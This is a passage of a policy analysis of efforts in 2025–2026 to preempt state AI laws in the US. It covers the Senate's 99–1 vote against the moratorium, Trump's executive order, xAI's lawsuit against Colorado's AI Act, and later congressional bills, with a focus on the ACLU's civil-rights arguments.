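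Brody had the better reading of the conditions, since "and" normally means that a law must meet all of them. But his reading leaves the words about generally applicable laws with almost no effect, a result courts usually try to avoid. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found no case that settles what the phrase would mean for AI. A court might also never have needed to apply the conditions. Frazier and Thierer noted that courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it clearly said so. A judge could therefore have held that a general civil rights law does not "regulate" AI.

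Frazier and Thierer's own advice to the states shows how narrow the exception was. They suggested that a state worried about AI in lending could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, so to be safe, the state would have needed a law that applied to human loan officers too.

New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools, Local Law 144 of 2021, is a useful test case for the House text. No court ever interpreted that text, so the analysis below is the author's own.

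Under the city's law, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, using ratios like the one in the EEOC's example of the personality test. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Employers that break these rules face civil penalties. The law does not require employers to stop using a tool that gets a bad audit result.

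The moratorium would have stopped the city from enforcing this law. A city is a political subdivision of a state, and vendors sell hiring software across state lines. The city also defines its automated tools in nearly the same words the House used for automated decision systems. None of the exceptions would have applied. The law's main purpose is not to speed up the use of AI, its penalties are civil, and it is not generally applicable, because an employer that relies on human interviewers does not need an audit. Similarly, Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void Illinois's law on AI in hiring.

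Other protections for the same job applicants would have survived, though how many depends on which reading of the House text is right:

| Law | If general state laws still applied to AI | On Brody's reading |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's audit and notice rules | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| State and city human rights laws, when applied to hiring software | Enforceable | Unenforceable |
| Title VII and the ADA | Enforceable | Enforceable |

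If a hiring tool had produced the same racial gap as that personality test, a rejected Black applicant could still have sued under Title VII on either reading. But without a published audit to show her the gap, she would have seen only her own rejection. She could have asked for the employer's data once a lawsuit was under way, but she would first have needed enough evidence to bring one.

The moratorium's supporters were therefore right that this kind of discrimination would have stayed illegal under existing law, but existing law would not have replaced the audits that help people detect it. Losing those audits would have mattered more because federal agencies were already giving disparate-impact cases low priority. The ACLU had the better argument on this point, although the audit law is modest and lets an employer publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

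### The 99–1 vote

Early on 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the larger budget bill, voted no. Blackburn, after leaving her deal with Cruz, had joined Cantwell, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in offering the amendment, No. 2814 (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Leadership Conference Urges Senators to Vote “YES” on Cantwell-Blackburn Amendment 2814*). It had the same purpose as No. 2763, the amendment named in the ACLU's letter. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

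Cruz voted to remove his own measure. He probably no longer had the votes to save it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could strike the moratorium by joining all 47 members of the Democratic caucus. Days earlier, the Texas Tribune (2025) had named Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the moratorium's most determined Republican opponents, and Collins was now sponsoring the amendment to remove it. Once the compromise failed, senators who supported the moratorium had little to gain from defending it on the record. Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", in remarks reprinted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. He said Trump had backed the five-year version, and he blamed "outside interests" for its collapse.

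The vote is therefore poor evidence that 99 senators opposed preemption, though it does show that this moratorium could not get even a simple majority in a bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass. Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle, but said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections, such as a children's online safety law. Inside Privacy reported that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. Supporters later tried to add it to the annual defense bill.

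The ACLU can claim only a small part of the credit. Republican senators objected that the moratorium would override useful laws in their own states and put broadband grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). The ACLU made both points, but Republican state officials were better placed to persuade the senators. Seventeen Republican governors had written to ask the Senate to "[l]et states function as the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be". They included the governors of Tennessee and Missouri, the home states of Blackburn and Hawley. The ACLU relied on the governors' letter, and Venzke listed all 17 states in his own letter.

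Forty state attorneys general, 260 state legislators and the conservative Heritage Foundation also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The attorneys general warned that the moratorium would affect hundreds of laws that legislatures of both parties had passed or were considering.

The ACLU's most distinctive argument was about algorithmic discrimination, which Blackburn did not mention in her statement on leaving the deal. The ACLU's promise to score the vote probably mattered most to Democrats, who already opposed the moratorium, and the Leadership Conference had made the same promise. But Cantwell's staff quoted the ACLU's letter in their campaign against the five-year compromise, so its warning about housing, credit and jobs became part of the debate in the final hours.

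## Executive action against state AI laws and the 2026 proposals in Congress

Three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the administration tried to restrain state AI laws without a vote in Congress. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 proposed that agencies "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding "AI-related" funds, and give less to states whose rules might make the funding less effective. The plan also proposed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, radio signals and cable television, evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its work under the Communications Act of 1934.

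The plan had no legal force until agencies acted on it. The administration promised to leave "prudent" state laws alone but did not define the term. The ACLU called for the plan's immediate withdrawal, arguing that Trump was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress".

On 11 December 2025 Trump went further by signing Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave several agencies specific tasks:

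| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny leftover BEAD money to states with laws on the list, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
| Agencies that award discretionary grants | Decide whether they may require states not to pass or enforce such laws | None |
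| FCC | Start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 |

Trump exempted child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI from the legislation he told his advisers to draft, but not from the task force, the Commerce list or the grant conditions. He did not exempt civil rights laws, although he left room to add other topics.

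### The case for one national standard

Trump justified the order by arguing that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate business beyond their own borders.

The first reason had become stronger since the summer. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai reported by S&P Global. Two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, complained that New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of advanced models, made the state a "de facto national regulator".

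State laws on advanced models have grown more alike, however. California and New York both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has adopted similar rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for the idea that states can create a national standard by passing matching laws. The laws still differ in places, since Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

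The argument about state borders is weaker in court than in politics. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A state law is more vulnerable if it favors local companies over outsiders, but most state AI laws treat them alike.

### The ACLU's legal argument

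The ACLU opposed the order when Trump signed it. *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* (Venzke, 2025) had already set out the ACLU's legal case in July, against the Action Plan.

Venzke began with the Spending Clause, the constitutional provision that lets Congress attach conditions to money it gives the states. He relied on two of the limits courts have set on this power. First, a state must have clear notice of a condition when it takes the money, so the government cannot impose new conditions on old grants. Second, the condition must relate to the purpose of the grant.

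He argued that the plan could break both rules. Agencies might judge a state's AI laws after it had accepted a grant, and "AI-related" was vague enough to cover money for schools, rural broadband and cybersecurity. Many of those programs have little to do with the aim of "unencumbered" AI development. Some commentators expected the plan to affect few grants, because it targeted only laws that hindered a federally funded program. Venzke replied that a hostile administration could stretch "hinder" to cover privacy laws or civil rights reporting. He acknowledged that much would depend on how agencies carried out the plan.

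The December order avoids part of the objection about notice. It covers "remaining" BEAD money, and Commerce must announce the conditions. For other grants, a state's promise not to enforce its law would last only while it received the money. This is closer to an ordinary offer than to a penalty imposed afterward. But states joined BEAD years before anyone mentioned AI laws, and until Commerce publishes its list, a state cannot know which of its laws count as "onerous".

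The order also addresses the expected objection about purpose by directing Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks. Courts have accepted fairly loose connections of this kind. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway money if its drinking age was below 21, because safe travel was a purpose of the highway program. Still, it is hard to see how a state law on résumé-scanning software would interfere with building broadband networks.

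A better objection is that Congress wrote the condition in *Dole* into a statute, and no statute ties BEAD money to AI laws. Congress considered such a condition in the moratorium bill, but the Senate removed it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argues more generally that the administration cannot change funding terms set by Congress. The administration's likely reply, according to the legal site Lawfare, is that the BEAD statute lets Commerce judge whether a state's spending plans are in the public interest, and that the state's AI policy is relevant to that judgment. A court would have to read "public interest" very broadly to agree.

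Venzke also argued that Congress gave the FCC power only over particular technologies. Courts have repeatedly stopped it from regulating others, most recently broadband internet service. Some courts have let the FCC block state rules on a service that it chose not to regulate itself, such as telephone calls made over the internet, but in those cases the service was inseparable from something within its authority. Software that scores job applicants has no such connection to the telephone network. Trump told the FCC only to consider a disclosure standard, so courts would have nothing to review until it adopted one.

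The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, thought the order had much less legal force than its wording suggested. The Justice Department cannot sue a state for violating an executive order. It needs a claim under a federal statute or the Constitution, which it could have brought without the order. Courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so neither the FCC nor the FTC can settle whether federal law preempts state law by announcing its view. The order also limits agencies to steps "consistent with applicable law".

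The Brennan Center less convincingly inferred that laws the industry had not challenged were probably sound. Several major laws had not yet taken effect, and companies often wait to sue until a law is about to affect them. xAI sued Colorado less than four months later.

### What agencies have done with the money

States would lose little if Commerce never offered the leftover BEAD money to anyone. About $21 billion remains from the construction grants, according to *New BEAD*, a post on the broadband blog POTs and PANs. The Commerce agency that runs BEAD held listening sessions on how to use the money, but then offered only a small part of it, for more construction. Neenan (2026) reported in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* on 12 November that states had received lists of places that might qualify. They had about three months to deal with challenges to the lists.

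An Associated Press report that ABC News carried in June 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, found no indication that the administration had withheld money under the order or gone to court against a state AI law. However, the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April.

A dispute over California's internet laws suggests that the threat of losing broadband money can still be effective. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the conditions the administration attached to California's $1.4 billion BEAD grant would bar the state for 14 years from enforcing its internet regulations, including net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. California took the money in November but said it still wanted to enforce the rules (Neenan, 2026,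 *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The case does not involve AI, and the administration has a better argument there that its conditions fit the grant's purpose, because internet rules affect broadband companies directly.

The order did not stop states from legislating. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. But many lawmakers dropped broad proposals to hold developers responsible for bias and turned to narrower subjects such as chatbots and children. The Associated Press traced this shift to governors who thought the broader bills too burdensome, so the order does not fully explain the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to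 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law Trump named in the order. It covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and college admissions. Both developers and the businesses that used their AI had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparate impact. The legislature had postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026.

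xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that developing a model is a form of expression protected by the First Amendment, and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and instructions to fit the state's views on fairness and race. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. xAI also challenged terms such as "historical discrimination" as too vague.

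The free-speech claim fits a chatbot better than a hiring tool, because a chatbot's answers resemble speech in some respects. A score an employer uses to reject an applicant looks more like part of the hiring decision, which governments have regulated for decades.

About two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that Colorado's requirement that companies prevent unintended disparate impact violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts states from treating people differently because of race or sex. The department reasoned, as it did in its June opinion on Title VII, that pressure to avoid unequal results leads companies to discriminate by race. It also objected that Colorado exempted some uses of AI meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

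The ACLU takes nearly the opposite view, since it wants companies to test for unequal effects. Neither the national ACLU nor its Colorado affiliate appears to have taken a public position on xAI's suit, but the department's theory would undermine the kind of law the ACLU has sought for years.

The disagreement is about what an employer does after finding a gap like the one in the EEOC's personality test. The employer could lower the passing score for Black applicants, but that would treat people differently by race, and Congress banned it for employment tests in 1991. Or the employer could find that one group of questions causes most of the gap and doesn't help predict job performance, and drop those questions. Every applicant would then take the same test under the same rules.

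The Justice Department's argument works against the first response but much less well against the second. The department's claim that Colorado would make models "produce false results" has a similar weakness, because correcting a model that learned from biased hiring decisions could make its predictions more accurate. The department has a point when the gap comes from a useful predictor. A company that must reduce such a gap may have to choose between accuracy and equal results, and a cautious one might quietly aim for a quota.

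The Supreme Court has not settled the issue. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), it allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but warned that badly designed liability could push defendants toward quotas. The decision supports the ACLU's view that such laws can be lawful. The exemption for diversity is harder to defend because it could allow a company to consider race openly. A court could strike down the exemption and leave the rest of the law in place.

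No court has ruled on these claims. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a request from xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado to pause enforcement while legislators reconsidered the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that, under the pause, Colorado cannot investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which would block the law during the case.

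Colorado then replaced the act with a new law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It relies mainly on notices, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. This probably weakens the Justice Department's claim, since a duty to tell people that AI was involved does not require equal results. McDermott still expected xAI and the department to challenge the new law.

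LawFuel reports that the pause also covers SB 26-189. Once Colorado's attorney general finishes the detailed rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction, so businesses may have to prepare for a law that the state cannot yet enforce.

The Colorado case shows the limits of the Brennan Center's reassurance. The order created no new power to sue, but the federal government backed a lawsuit, and within weeks the legislature gave up the country's broadest law on algorithmic discrimination. The order was not the only cause, since Governor Polis had criticized the original act from the start and legislators had postponed it before Trump signed the order.

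### From the defense bill to the draft of June 2026

In late 2025 Republican leaders also tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill nearly every year, so it often carries measures that would struggle to pass alone. Members of both parties objected. On 19 November, a coalition sent congressional leaders Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). A week later, the Office of Rep. Matsui's *Matsui letter opposing AI moratorium and proposed AI preemption executive order* (2025), from a group of House members, opposed both the measure and the order that Trump was preparing.

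The final text of the defense bill, released on 7 December, left preemption out, as Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) notes. The ACLU later wrote that Congress had "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption. That is accurate for the 99–1 vote but overstated for the defense bill. Negotiators dropped preemption from the bill without a recorded vote, so nobody knows how many members would have supported it. Trump signed his order four days after the text came out.

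On 20 March 2026 the White House published legislative proposals urging Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that were too burdensome, according to *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, along with their authority over zoning and their own use of AI. They could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with effects on national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

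The proposal is easier to defend than the moratorium because it distinguishes between development and use, and the case for federal rules is strongest for development, as the Carnegie Endowment had argued. The ACLU does not appear to have published a response to the March proposals.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the same distinction in a 269-page draft bill released on 4 June. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use and deployment. In return, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the largest developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, submit to audits twice a year and report serious incidents. Violations could have cost up to $1 million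 a day, and state attorneys general could have enforced some of the standards.

Responding for the ACLU, Jina John said states "must be able to protect their own residents from harm". The ACLU warned that the draft would largely prohibit states from regulating developers, whether through privacy, antidiscrimination or safety laws. John also objected to giving technology companies "a blank check to deploy these technologies" without state oversight.

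Her last point overstates the draft's effect, because the draft expressly left the regulation of deployment to the states. New York City's bias audit law would probably have survived, since it applies to employers that use hiring software. The ACLU's concern about developers was better founded. A state could no longer have required developers to check a model for discriminatory patterns before selling it, as Colorado's original act effectively did. The draft's new federal duties would not have replaced such checks, because they dealt with catastrophic risks, defined as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage.

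An employer often cannot find the source of a model's bias on its own, because it did not choose the training data and may not be able to inspect the model. State law could still have held the employer responsible for the result, which might have led it to demand tests from the developer. But a small employer has little bargaining power with a large vendor.

More than 130 groups, including the Service Employees International Union and Common Cause, asked Congress to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the states' current minimum protections into a federal maximum.

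### The bills pending in December 2026

The sponsors narrowed their proposal over the following weeks. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set one national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risks. The sponsors argued that this would protect the public while giving developers one set of rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). States could still regulate harms involving children, jobs and discrimination, according to the journalist Rebecca Kern, quoted by Broadband Breakfast. This version therefore conflicted much less with the ACLU's main concerns than the June draft had.

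The ACLU's next public objection to an AI measure in Congress came on 15 September, when it urged senators to block section 509 of the Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill (ACLU, 2026). The section would let companies seek waivers for "AI test projects" from federal financial regulators' rules, including those on privacy and civil rights. The ACLU warned that a company could use a waiver to test lending software without considering discrimination or telling applicants why they were rejected.

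By December the leading proposals for regulating advanced AI no longer preempted stronger state laws. On 19 November Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve those laws. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called the absence of preemption from all three "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

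The ACLU does not appear to have taken a position on any of the three proposals. They would leave state civil rights laws in place, which removes the ACLU's main objection to the earlier proposals. But they deal mostly with dangerous capabilities and would not replace the lost federal guidance on hiring, housing or credit.

Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised bill, and the original FRONTIER Act, with its uniform standard, is still before two House committees. Neither version is likely to pass soon. All unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats then regain control. Kern expects some of them to prefer waiting so they can seek stronger safeguards than Republicans would accept now.
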